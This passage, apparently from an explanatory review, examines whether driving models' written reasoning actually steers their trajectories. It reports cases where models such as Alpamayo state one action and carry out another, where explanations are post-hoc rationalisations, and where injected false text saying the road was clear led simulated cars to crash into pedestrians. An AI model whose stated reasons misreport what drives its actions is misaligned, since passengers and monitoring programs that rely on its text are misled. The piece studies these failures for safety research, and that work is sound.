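A simpler test compares what the model writes with what it does, without interfering with it. ORION did best on this test among the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Its stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down was compatible with its movement in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Alpamayo-1.5's score fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car.

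Part of the mismatch comes from timing. Alpamayo tended to brake early and reach a crawl well before the obstacle, and then kept writing that it should slow down.

The scoring rule may explain more of it. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, Nguyen and colleagues classed virtually every Alpamayo movement as holding speed, whatever the text. Their rule counted a movement as a change of speed only if the target speed for the next step differed from the current speed by more than 10%. The simulation runs ten steps a second. If the target applies to a single step, a car at 3 metres per second would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to count as slowing, so the rule would miss gentle braking.

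Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's text committed it to the left or right and checked which side its path ended on.

| | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

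AutoVLA's path barely changed when the researchers changed the meaning of its text, despite its impressive score. The driving instructions that AutoVLA also receives may explain both results. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn, without one affecting the other.

For the Alpamayo models, the side stated in the reasoning matched the side where the car would end up 49% of the time, no better than chance. Yet *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) found 100% agreement for sideways movements in Alpamayo-R1. Both studies used drives from the same NVIDIA collection, so the data are unlikely to explain the difference.

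The scoring may be a better explanation. Mayumu and colleagues' perfect scores were for keeping the lane and for nudging. A car that writes that it will keep its lane can easily do so, and Manalu and colleagues left such cases out. For turns, Mayumu and colleagues define agreement as a movement of more than one metre towards the stated side. They don't define it for nudges, and a rule that accepted a shift to either side would pass a car that wrote "left" and moved right.

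But judging a path by the side it ends on can wrongly fail a car that did what it wrote. On a road that bends to the right, a car that nudges left around a parked van will still finish to the right of the direction it was facing at the start. Nudges are small, so the bend could easily determine which side the path ends on. AutoVLA's paths were typically 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns at junctions, where this problem hardly arises.

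The true figure for Alpamayo-R1 is probably between the two. A fairer test would compare the paths a model plans from "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene, because the bend would then affect both equally. Manalu and colleagues made edits of this kind but reported only how far the paths moved apart, not in which direction.

### Where the 42.5% comes from

Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 clips and reported an overall fidelity of 42.5%. This figure is an average of two quite different scores, so it doesn't mean that fewer than half of the explanations are true.

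One score, which averaged 35.3%, compares the objects in the sentence with those in the scene. After filtering for nearby road users, it divides the number of objects that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If there is a car ahead, a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, "Slow down for the car ahead" would score one out of three, or 33%, even if only the car ahead affected the braking. The score therefore penalises an explanation for leaving out irrelevant objects, even though a good explanation should leave them out.

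The same problem affects the 94 cases of "missed pedestrians". The filter counts any pedestrian within 30 metres in front of or behind the car and within 15 metres to the side. Many of these pedestrians may have been irrelevant to the manoeuvre, and a model can detect a person without mentioning them. In 25 of 282 cases, the model made the opposite error and named something that was not there.

The other score, which averaged 49.6%, compares the stated action with the path. In its most worrying component, Alpamayo-R1 failed to carry out 37.9% of the stops stated in its reasoning. This matters for safety because a passenger or monitoring program relying on the text would expect the car to stop.

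Some of those stops may have been unfinished when the plan ended. To count as a stop, the path had to end at less than 0.5 metres per second, and Alpamayo plans only 6.4 seconds ahead. A car that starts at 15 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared is still moving at 2.2 metres per second when the plan ends, so it fails the test even though it is on course to stop. Announced slowing is less affected by this problem but still failed in 31% of cases, so unfinished stops are unlikely to explain all the failures.

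Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical standard for faithfulness:

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

Here R is the reasoning, T the trajectory and X the scene. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The formula requires that, once the scene is known, the reasoning adds no information about the trajectory. The idea is that good reasoning depends on the scene rather than being made up to fit the trajectory.

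Text that plays no part in the driving meets this standard perfectly. Random words would reveal nothing about the path, so the mutual information would be zero. It would also be zero for a model that computed its text and path separately from the same images, with no randomness in either.

A model whose text controls the car can fail the standard. If an obstacle can be passed equally well on either side, a model might pick "left" or "right" at random, write it down and always follow what it wrote. The scene leaves both sides equally likely and the text settles which one the car takes, so the mutual information between text and path, given the scene, is one bit, and the standard would reject the model.

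In 88 of the 100 clips, Alpamayo-R1 did not give the same explanation in all three runs, although only the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, had changed. Some of these explanations may differ only in wording, but others may give different causes. A passenger who asked for the reason would then get an answer that depended partly on chance.

Text that varies between runs can still be faithful, because Alpamayo's path also starts from random noise. If the path changed with the text each time, the text could still be guiding the path. To find out, a tester would have to compare each explanation with the path from the same run or, better, insert one run's explanation into another run.

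The variation also weakens Mayumu and colleagues' last experiment. They blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of the picture, then called the response faithful if both the text and the path changed. This happened in 221 of 265 cases, or 83.4%. But text that often changes with the seed will often change after blurring too, even if it has nothing to do with the path. They report no comparable rate for unblurred images, so the 83.4% is poor evidence of faithfulness. The 38 "silent failures", in which the path changed and the text did not, are equally hard to interpret.

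### How words can match without steering

ORION's words usually matched its movements, but their meaning did not steer it. Alpamayo-1.5's words often failed to match, although their meaning did have an effect. A simplified planner shows how both can happen. Suppose it chooses its braking by mixing two influences:

b = (1 − k) · v + k · t

Here b is the braking the car applies, v is the braking that the images and ego history indicate, and t is the braking that the text indicates. The weight of the text is k, which is between 0 and 1.

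When k is zero, the planner's text matches its braking only because both come from the same images, as in Model B. Nguyen and colleagues explain ORION's high score this way.

Now let k be 0.15. The road is empty, but the model mistakenly writes that it must stop for a pedestrian. The images alone would produce no braking and the text alone would produce 2 metres per second squared, so the car brakes at 0.3. An observer would conclude that the car had ignored the text, even though the text caused all of the braking.

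Comparing the words with the car's movements tests whether b is close to t, while editing the text measures k. A high score on one does not imply a high score on the other, so match rates cannot replace text-editing results. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), by Song, Huai and colleagues, has a related limit. It found that models could plan well without generating any reasoning, but as Manalu and colleagues point out, comparing differently trained models does not show whether one model's path depends on its own words.

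A mismatch can still expose a false explanation, which is the basis of the consistency check that Foutter and colleagues proposed.

### When the text is wrong

If the written reasoning steers the car, mistakes in that reasoning also affect how the car drives. Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, and their simulations show both sides of it.

On one empty suburban street, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate on a clear road, it finished the route every time. Its explanation for standing still was faithful in the sense that the text about imaginary obstacles helped keep it stopped.

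The opposite error, treating a blocked road as clear, is more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly gave Alpamayo-1.5 text saying the way was clear. Without this text, the car had stopped every time.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

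The text's influence therefore seems to depend on how prominent the obstacle is in the images. Four trials of each kind are too few to find the threshold, and the pedestrian might have had more influence with real images. The pattern is still bad for safety, because the text had the most influence when the obstacle was easiest to overlook.

Even a small weight on the text can matter. In the simplified planner, suppose the car would brake at 2 metres per second squared based on the images alone, but the text wrongly describes a clear road. With k at 0.15, the car brakes at 1.7 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, it needs 29 metres to stop, so it fails to stop before a crosswalk 25 metres away.

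A developer could avoid this by giving the text no influence, but then nobody could rely on the text to explain the driving. Errors in the text are common enough for this trade-off to matter. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 126 of ORION's explanations by hand and found that 14.3% contradicted themselves. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, ORION often described vehicles that did not exist.

ORION's text doesn't explain its driving but can still disturb it, so ORION is not a good example of robustness. False statements about pedestrians made it speed up rather than stop, and long strings of one repeated word cut its average speed by almost half. A planner that ignored the text would have driven the same way throughout.

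## What drives the manoeuvre when the stated reason does not?

If a driving model plans much the same path whatever it writes, something other than the writing must produce that path. Blanking the cameras changed the path much more than changing the meaning of the text did, but a camera image shows many things the model could be responding to, and the models also receive route instructions and a record of the car's recent motion (ego history). To find out which of these affect the path, researchers have withheld them, falsified them and traced their effects inside the network.

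### Braking because the car is already braking

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what a human driver did, regardless of what information the network uses. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described one consequence in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Suppose the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an almost perfect sign of braking and much easier to detect than a pedestrian, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. When the network is driving, the light comes on only after it has braked, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

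Covering the dashboard would hide the light, but the car's record of its own recent motion contains the same information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers this more common form of the problem, in which a network given that record learns to repeat its previous action. Suppose a one-minute drive contains a single five-second stop, and the network makes ten decisions a second. A program that always repeated the driver's previous action would be wrong at only two of the 600 decisions, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends. It would match the driver 99.7% of the time, but if it controlled a moving car, it would never brake.

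*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern in general terms. Causally confused networks have low error in open-loop tests, which compare a plan with a recorded drive, but perform poorly in closed-loop tests, where the network's own actions determine what it encounters next.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists the cases researchers have found since. In the "inertia problem", a car that has stopped stays stopped, because in the recordings a stationary car was usually still stationary a moment later. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. One earlier paper rejects the diagnosis and blames covariate shift, in which a network's own actions lead it into situations the recordings do not cover. The dispute matters little for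 judging a stated reason, because "slowing for the pedestrian" is false under either explanation if the car is braking only because it was already braking.

### How well can a model drive without cameras?

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues measured how much a modern driving model can achieve with this kind of information. They built a training set called DriveMind from about 50,000 moments in nuPlan, a collection of real drives. Each sample has images from eight cameras and a text listing three kinds of "priors": the car's positions and speeds over the past three seconds, its current speed, and the next point on its route. The model has to write its reasoning and then a trajectory for the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the decisions in the training examples. It was shown the future trajectory and told to sound as if it were predicting, so these labels were post-hoc rationalisations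 too.

The researchers trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on different parts of this material. They tested each version on 14 types of scene, with 200 scenes of each type. Scores run from 0 to 100, and these are the results for a three-second plan:

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
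| Without reasoning or cameras | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| With reasoning, without history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Also without current speed | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Also without the route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning hardly changed the scores, and neither did removing both the reasoning and the cameras. Even in scenes where the car was waiting for a pedestrian to cross, the model without either scored 90.81, compared with 90.14 for the model with both. A car waiting for a pedestrian is usually already stationary or slow, so its recent speeds predict well what the driver did next.

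Song and colleagues conclude that the models plan from the priors and that the reasoning is a by-product. The scores alone do not establish this, because a model trained with images may still use them.

The large drop in the lower half of the table is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. Of the 38 points lost, 25 went when the researchers removed the current speed. The pictures all come from a single moment, so they don't show how fast the car is moving. In three seconds, a car travelling at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres, while one travelling at 15 metres per second covers 45. Any planner needs the speed to work out where the car will be, so using it is not a shortcut. The ten points lost by removing the history are better evidence of one, since a model can use the fact that the car has been slowing to decide whether it should slow.

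A three-second horizon also makes extrapolation look like good driving, because errors have little time to grow. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) used a baseline that keeps the car going straight at its present speed. Over 6.4 seconds, the baseline was on average 6.32 metres away from the human driver's path, compared with 2.00 metres for Alpamayo-R1. If such errors come from steady acceleration or braking, they grow with the square of the time, so the baseline would be only about 1.4 metres off over three seconds.

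Cameras matter more when the car's past motion gives no hint of the hazard. In a simulation described in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), the testers placed a stationary vehicle on the route that the car had taken in the original recording. The model slowed down when its cameras were on, but without them it continued close to the original route as if the vehicle were not there. This is only one illustrative scene, but it shows that tests on ordinary recorded drives can miss how much a model relies on its cameras.

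### Why equal scores can hide different paths

The current version of the study partly addresses Manalu and colleagues' objection to comparing differently trained models, because its researchers also edited the reasoning directly. When they swapped the stated decision, the three-second open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39.

This result suggests that the text has little influence, but the score is too coarse to prove it. For each scene, nuPlan calculates

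score = 100 · M · (2A + 2F + H + h) / 6

Each letter stands for a test that the plan either passes (1) or fails (0). A and F test the plan's average and final distance from the human driver's path, and the plan passes each if that distance is no more than 8 metres. H and h are the corresponding tests for the car's heading. A three-second plan fails M if it strays more than 6 metres from the human driver's path at over 30% of the moments tested.

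Suppose the human driver is travelling at 10 metres per second and begins to brake at 1 metre per second squared. After three seconds, a plan that holds its speed will be 4.5 metres ahead of the human driver. It still passes every test and scores 100, as does a plan that brakes exactly like the human. Changing "slow down" to "keep speed" could therefore turn one plan into the other without changing the score. The text-editing studies of 2026 avoided this problem by measuring the distance between the two paths directly.

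### Giving the model a false past

In the most convincing part of their study, which doesn't depend on scores, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. They left the images and the car's current speed unchanged.

In one scene the road curves to the left. With the true history, the model planned a path that ended 3.6 metres to the left. With the mirrored history, it wrote that the car should "steer more sharply to the left" but planned a path that ended 1.4 metres to the right. The researchers checked this model's outputs by hand and found the same contradiction in every sample they tested. OmniDrive also reversed its planned direction.

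The history therefore helped cause the planned turn. The curve the text cited was still in the images, but it did not prevent the wrong turn. This is stronger evidence than the table of scores because it comes from one trained model and shows the direction of the change.

A second test added a small sideways speed to the text. The researchers compared the movement of the path's endpoint with the distance the car would cover if it simply drifted at that speed:

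relative effect = distance the endpoint moved / (δ · v · T)

Here v is the car's speed, T is the three-second horizon and δ is the size of the false drift as a share of v. A value of 1 means the endpoint moved as far as the false drift alone would carry the car. At δ = 0.1 the value was 2.17, and the endpoint moved 5.89 metres on average. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without DriveMind training, had a value of 1.35.

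Song and colleagues are too harsh in arguing that a model that reasoned from the images would have ignored the false number. A still image shows where the car is but not how fast it is drifting, so a cautious planner might reasonably correct for a reported drift. But a correction would steer against the drift, and in the published examples the plans steered in the same direction as the drift. In one of them, the model planned a sideways swerve for a car waiting at a red light, while still writing that the car should remain stopped.

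Rewarding better explanations did not remove the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that mattered in each scene. It learned to mention more than 70% of them, but the false drift still moved the endpoint of its path by 5.77 metres. None of the rewards depended on whether the path matched the explanation, so the model could write better explanations without relying on them more.

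### Removing one object at a time

A car can also respond to the street but name the wrong object as its reason. To find out which objects affect a car's path, Panda, Maia and colleagues (*What Do They See?*, 2026) started with pictures of 210 busy scenes in Boston and Singapore. They used an image generator to make 3,062 copies, each with one object replaced by plausible background. They then ran Alpamayo 1 on each copy and its original, averaged the paths it produced for each picture, and measured the mean distance between the two average paths.

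| Removed object | Number removed | Mean shift of the path | Scenes in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 9 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 48 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 78 |

Much of this is reassuring. Traffic lights affected the path more than cars did, although they take up far less of the picture. Where the researchers could identify a light's colour, removing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres on average and removing a green one by 0.23 metres.

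Some results were strange. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. If the model's stated reason for braking had been the person stepping out, a passenger would have had no reason to doubt it. But Panda and colleagues measured only the paths and did not compare them with the model's sentences.

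Their rankings are also unstable. When they changed nothing but the random seed, only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. Over three runs, an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. Random rankings of a scene's roughly 15 objects would vary by about 7.5 places, so these rankings carry only a little information. A single surprising result, such as the tennis racket, may be partly chance. Redrawing a patch of empty road would show how far the path moves when nothing relevant has changed.

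Panda and colleagues also found that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the whole scene, not just the most dangerous object. But about half of the removals would bring the path closer even if they shifted it in directions unrelated to the human's path.

The set-up probably hides some causes, because the researchers blacked out every camera except the front one, supplied a single still picture and left the ego history unchanged. Removing one object at a time can also miss causes when several objects are each enough to make the car stop. Panda and colleagues give the example of a person on the crosswalk and two red lights, each of which is a reason to stop.

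### When fog changes both the words and the path

Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, changed image quality instead of content. They degraded the images from 1,996 recorded drives in eight ways: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, darkness and glare. Alpamayo-R1 then wrote a new explanation and planned a new path for each version.

The explanation changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 cases, or 34%. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj present this 5.3-fold difference as evidence that a stable explanation indicates a reliable plan.

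These distances are easy to misread. They are not average displacement errors. The study squares the gap at each of the path's 64 points, adds the squares and takes the square root:

deviation = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₆₄²)

If the two paths are one metre apart at every point, the deviation is eight metres, so a deviation of 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres, and one of 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The ADE, measured against the human driver's path, rose most under the heaviest noise, from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

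The changed explanations need not have caused the changed paths. Alpamayo's action expert also reads the stored image information, so one misreading of the image can alter both. Suppose fog makes the network lose track of the car ahead in 30% of scenes, and the text has no influence on the path at all:

| | Car ahead still detected (70%) | Car ahead lost (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the explanation changes | 10% | 90% |
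| Deviation of the path | 3 m | 25 m |

In this invented case, the explanation changes in 34% of scenes. The average deviation is 20.5 metres where it changes and 4.0 metres where it does not, a ratio of about 5. These numbers are close to the real ones, even though the explanation has no effect on the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept this point and describe the link as correlational, because the text and the path may share the same internal information.

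Random numbers may be another shared cause of changes in the explanation and the path. The researchers reset the random seed before every run so that chance would not affect the comparison. But if the program uses the same sequence of random numbers to choose Alpamayo's words and then to generate the starting noise for its path, a longer or shorter explanation changes that starting noise. The results for the mildest noise would fit this. The path deviated by more than 5 metres in 18.8% of clips and the explanation changed in 18.1%, yet the average error against the human driver's path grew by only a centimetre.

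In one experiment, the researchers did alter the text. They cut the explanation to a single token (a word or part of a word), and the error on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. So generating a sentence seems to help this model. But as in the tests that deleted the text, the model may have done worse only because missing text was unfamiliar. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that stronger controls are needed, such as dummy text of the same length.

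Darkness, by contrast, changed 39% of the explanations but increased the error by only 0.05 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that ego history kept the path in place while the reasoning changed. That can only be part of the answer, because more than half of the paths in the dark still deviated by over 5 metres, many without becoming less accurate.

A changed explanation could still be a useful warning, even if it has no effect on the path. Under the mildest noise, a change of wording caught 78.7% of the cases that the researchers counted as unsafe and raised a false alarm in 4.1% of the others. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63.3% and raised false alarms in 27.1%. But the test compares each degraded picture with a clean copy, which a car in real fog does not have. The researchers counted a case as unsafe if it had either a deviation of more than 5 metres or a typical gap of only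 about 0.6 metres.

### Looking inside the network

In all these experiments, researchers change an input and observe the output. If they have access to the model's internal numbers, they can also try to follow the decision as the network computes it.

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to read. Song and colleagues added up the attention one of their models gave each input while writing its trajectory. In the final layer, 27% went to the priors, 19% to the model's own reasoning and less than 2% to the images. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. But attention is only a partial guide to causes, and a share of 19% cannot show that the reasoning had no effect. The model also computed its reasoning partly from the images, so the planner may get information about the images by attending to the text. The mirrored-history test is better evidence about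 this model than its attention weights are.

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that matter most to an output. A common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This can miss a decisive object. Suppose a network brakes according to

b = min(3, 10p)

where p, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian. At p = 0.9, the braking is already at its maximum of 3 metres per second squared. A slight change in the evidence makes no difference, so the map leaves the pedestrian dark. Removing her completely would end the braking. Other methods cover parts of the picture and watch the output, but Panda and colleagues warn that they can confuse the importance of an object with the effect of the mask.

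A probe tests whether a network's internal state contains a particular piece of information. The researcher records the internal numbers h for many scenes and trains a simple classifier on them, such as

P(pedestrian crossing) = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into a probability. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the method to what a driving network predicts about surrounding vehicles as well as to its own plan. An accurate probe shows that the information is available in h. The planner may still ignore it. A network could register a pedestrian perfectly well and brake only for the car in front, and the probe would give the same answer as if it had braked for her.

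Panda and colleagues compared runs of Alpamayo 1 with and without each object. They traced the effect of removing the object up to the last position in the language network before the action expert, the part that plans the path. In about 17% of cases, the removal changed little at that position but affected the accuracy of the path more than usual. They infer that some influence bypasses that position, which is possible because the action expert can read everything the language network has stored. They acknowledge that their comparisons show what differs between two runs but not which of the differences caused the new path.

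Steering can show that. The researcher adds a chosen direction v to the internal state while the network is running,

h′ = h + λv

and observes whether the output changes with λ, the strength of the push. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes such interventions as one of the most direct ways to find out whether a feature influences a model or is merely correlated with its behaviour. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the weights of trained probes as the directions. When the researchers pushed a model from "left blinker" towards "right blinker", its description of a truck could change accordingly. The direction therefore affected what the model wrote, though the experiment says nothing about how a car would drive.

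Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find directions without deciding in advance what to look for. This second network rewrites the internal state as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses one to extract concepts from end-to-end driving models, because single neurons often mix unrelated features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) also adjusted the strength of the features they found in a simple planner with one camera. Strengthening a feature moved the path steadily further in the same direction, and different features changed the car's sideways position, the curve of its path or its braking.

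This shows that those features can control the car, but not that a given feature caused a given stop, since a strong artificial push may have effects that the feature never has at its normal strength. To test the stated reason "slowing for the pedestrian", a researcher would have to find the feature that responds to pedestrians, switch it off in the scene where the car braked, and check whether the car still brakes. The planner that Gagvani and colleagues steered gives no reasons that anyone could check this way, and the blinker experiment changed a model's words without testing a trajectory.

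## Can a car be built so that its stated reasons are its real ones?

Searching a trained network for the cause of one decision is slow and often inconclusive. Engineers can instead try to design the car so that the reason it reports is the one it used. The oldest way to do this is to write the car's driving rules by hand.

### Rules in order of rank

A planner that adds up weighted penalties rarely has a single reason for its choice, because every penalty contributes to the total. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues rank the car's rules instead. They developed the method for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the parts maker Aptiv.

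In their system, a rule is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x). The number is zero if the outcome fully complies and grows as the violation gets worse. A speed limit can count the seconds spent above it. A rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

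for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

The preferred outcome may therefore do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. When every rule has its own rank, the planner can compare two trajectories from the top rule down and stop at the first rule on which they differ.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped half in the lane and a person is standing beside it. The car can squeeze past inside its lane, 0.6 metres from the person, or cross the centre line and leave 1.5 metres. An invented planner scores both trajectories on three ranked rules:

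| Rank | Rule and measure | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No collisions: speed at impact | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Clearance from people: metres short of 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | Lane keeping: seconds over the line | 0 | 2.5 |

The trajectories tie on collisions, so clearance decides and the car crosses the line. The log can record "crossed the line; deciding rule: clearance, 0 against 0.9". This explanation is faithful by the causal definition, because without the clearance rule the planner would have gone on to lane keeping and kept the car in its lane. Lane keeping could not have outweighed clearance even if the car had needed 25 seconds over the line. It could in a weighted planner that gave, for example, 10 penalty points per missing metre and 5 per second over the line. Staying would then get 9 points and crossing 12.5, so the car would stay.

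The deciding rule does not always pass the deletion test. If the rule at rank 3 had been a comfort rule that also favoured crossing, deleting the clearance rule would have left the choice unchanged. A real planner also compares many more than two candidates, and the winner may beat each of them on a different rule. A complete log would therefore include the rejected trajectory along with the rule.

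Censi and colleagues deliberately allow rules to remain unranked. If nobody has ranked clearance against lane keeping, the rulebook does not determine whether the car squeezes past an obstacle or crosses the line. Another part of the software then determines the choice, and a log that gave a rule as the reason would be false.

In one experiment, researchers made the planner of nuTonomy's test car respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at up to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the planner's rules counted all collisions equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rules ranked collisions that were the car's own fault above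 those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

Only the ranking had changed, so it was a real reason for the different choice. But the two vehicles did not exist, because the experimenters had supplied false information. A log entry such as "stayed in lane to avoid an at-fault collision" would accurately describe the calculation but be wrong about what was on the street.

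The log in the delivery van example would have the same fault if the "person" was really a traffic cone. An investigator might discover this if the log also included the camera images and the object list. A missed object is harder to find. If perception missed an oncoming motorcyclist, both trajectories would score zero on collisions, and nothing in the planner's log would indicate that the rider was there.

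### A distance that triggers the brakes

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wrote, "If an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason." They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* puts this last duty above the rules about lane lines, as the rulebook did.

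For the rule about hitting from behind, the minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a while it is still responding and then brakes by at least b, and that the front car never brakes harder than B.

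Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 25.7 metres. If the gap shrinks below this, the rear car must start braking at a rate of at least b within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that always does this will never hit the front car, as long as the front car never brakes harder than B and does not reverse.

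"Braked because the gap was unsafe" is then an exact reason, but it depends on numbers someone chose. The car in the example has to brake because its actual gap is 23 metres. If its makers had set B at 6 instead of 8, the safe gap would be 21 metres and the car would not have to brake. With no limit on B, the safe gap would be almost 40 metres, and the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. A useful log would record them too, because they can affect the decision as much as the gap itself.

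The model calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each other road user, and the car applies the strictest. The software can therefore identify which road user set the limit, and which others would have required braking if that one had been absent.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not prescribe how the rest of the planner works, so developers can put it around a learned network. When the safety layer overrides the network, the logged reason is the real one. Otherwise, the log shows only that the network's plan was within the limits. The proof covers only planning, so for sensing errors Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on offline testing and on at least two independent systems to detect each object.

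### Traffic law that a computer can run

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) translates the junction rules of the UK Highway Code into a restricted form of English that a computer can run as logic. Before entering a junction, a simulated car checks these rules to see whether it has permission. The program returns the answer with the steps that led to it, which investigators could later read to find out why the car acted. An ambulance with a legitimate reason to pass a red light gets permission where an ordinary car does not.

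The trace fully explains why a manoeuvre was permitted, but permission is only part of the reason for it. In the simulation, cars choose their turns at random and can drive with the legal rules switched off. "The light was green" explains why a car was allowed to turn left, but not why it chose to, since the choice was random. Sartor and colleagues also assume that the sensor readings are correct, and they acknowledge that phrases such as "take extra care" are hard to turn into logic.

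Writing enough rules is a larger problem. nuTonomy's production software had about 15, which covered a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including rules for rare situations, such as not scaring farm animals. *ScenicRules* (2026) argues that the right order of priority among rules also changes with the driving context, and adjusts the order automatically to fit which trajectories people prefer. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), explicit rules fell out of favour because they were rigid, and are returning in hybrid systems. Engineers are still building rulebooks into controllers, as in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026).

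### Copying a planner's reasons into a network

A network might avoid this rigidity and still learn to give reasons the way a rule-based planner does. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three rule-based planners in simulation and recorded their internal calculations. They converted each record into text with four parts (scene, active constraint, candidates and decision) and trained a four-billion-parameter model to write this text before generating its trajectory.

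These labels are better than the ones annotators write after watching a drive, because when a label gives a short gap as the reason for braking, the gap really did make the teacher brake. The model's average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without reasoning to 0.26 metres with detailed reasoning. The share of clearly wrong trajectories fell from 8.3% to 6.4%.

Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the motion "by construction". This is true of the teachers, but the student only learns to imitate their reasoning and motion. It could write "gap too short" because the teacher would have, and brake because its speed record shows it is already slowing. Gao and colleagues did not overwrite the student's text to see whether its motion would change. They also measured error against the teachers' trajectories, not against human driving, and none of the tests let the student's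 actions affect what happened next.

### Forcing the decision through a few words

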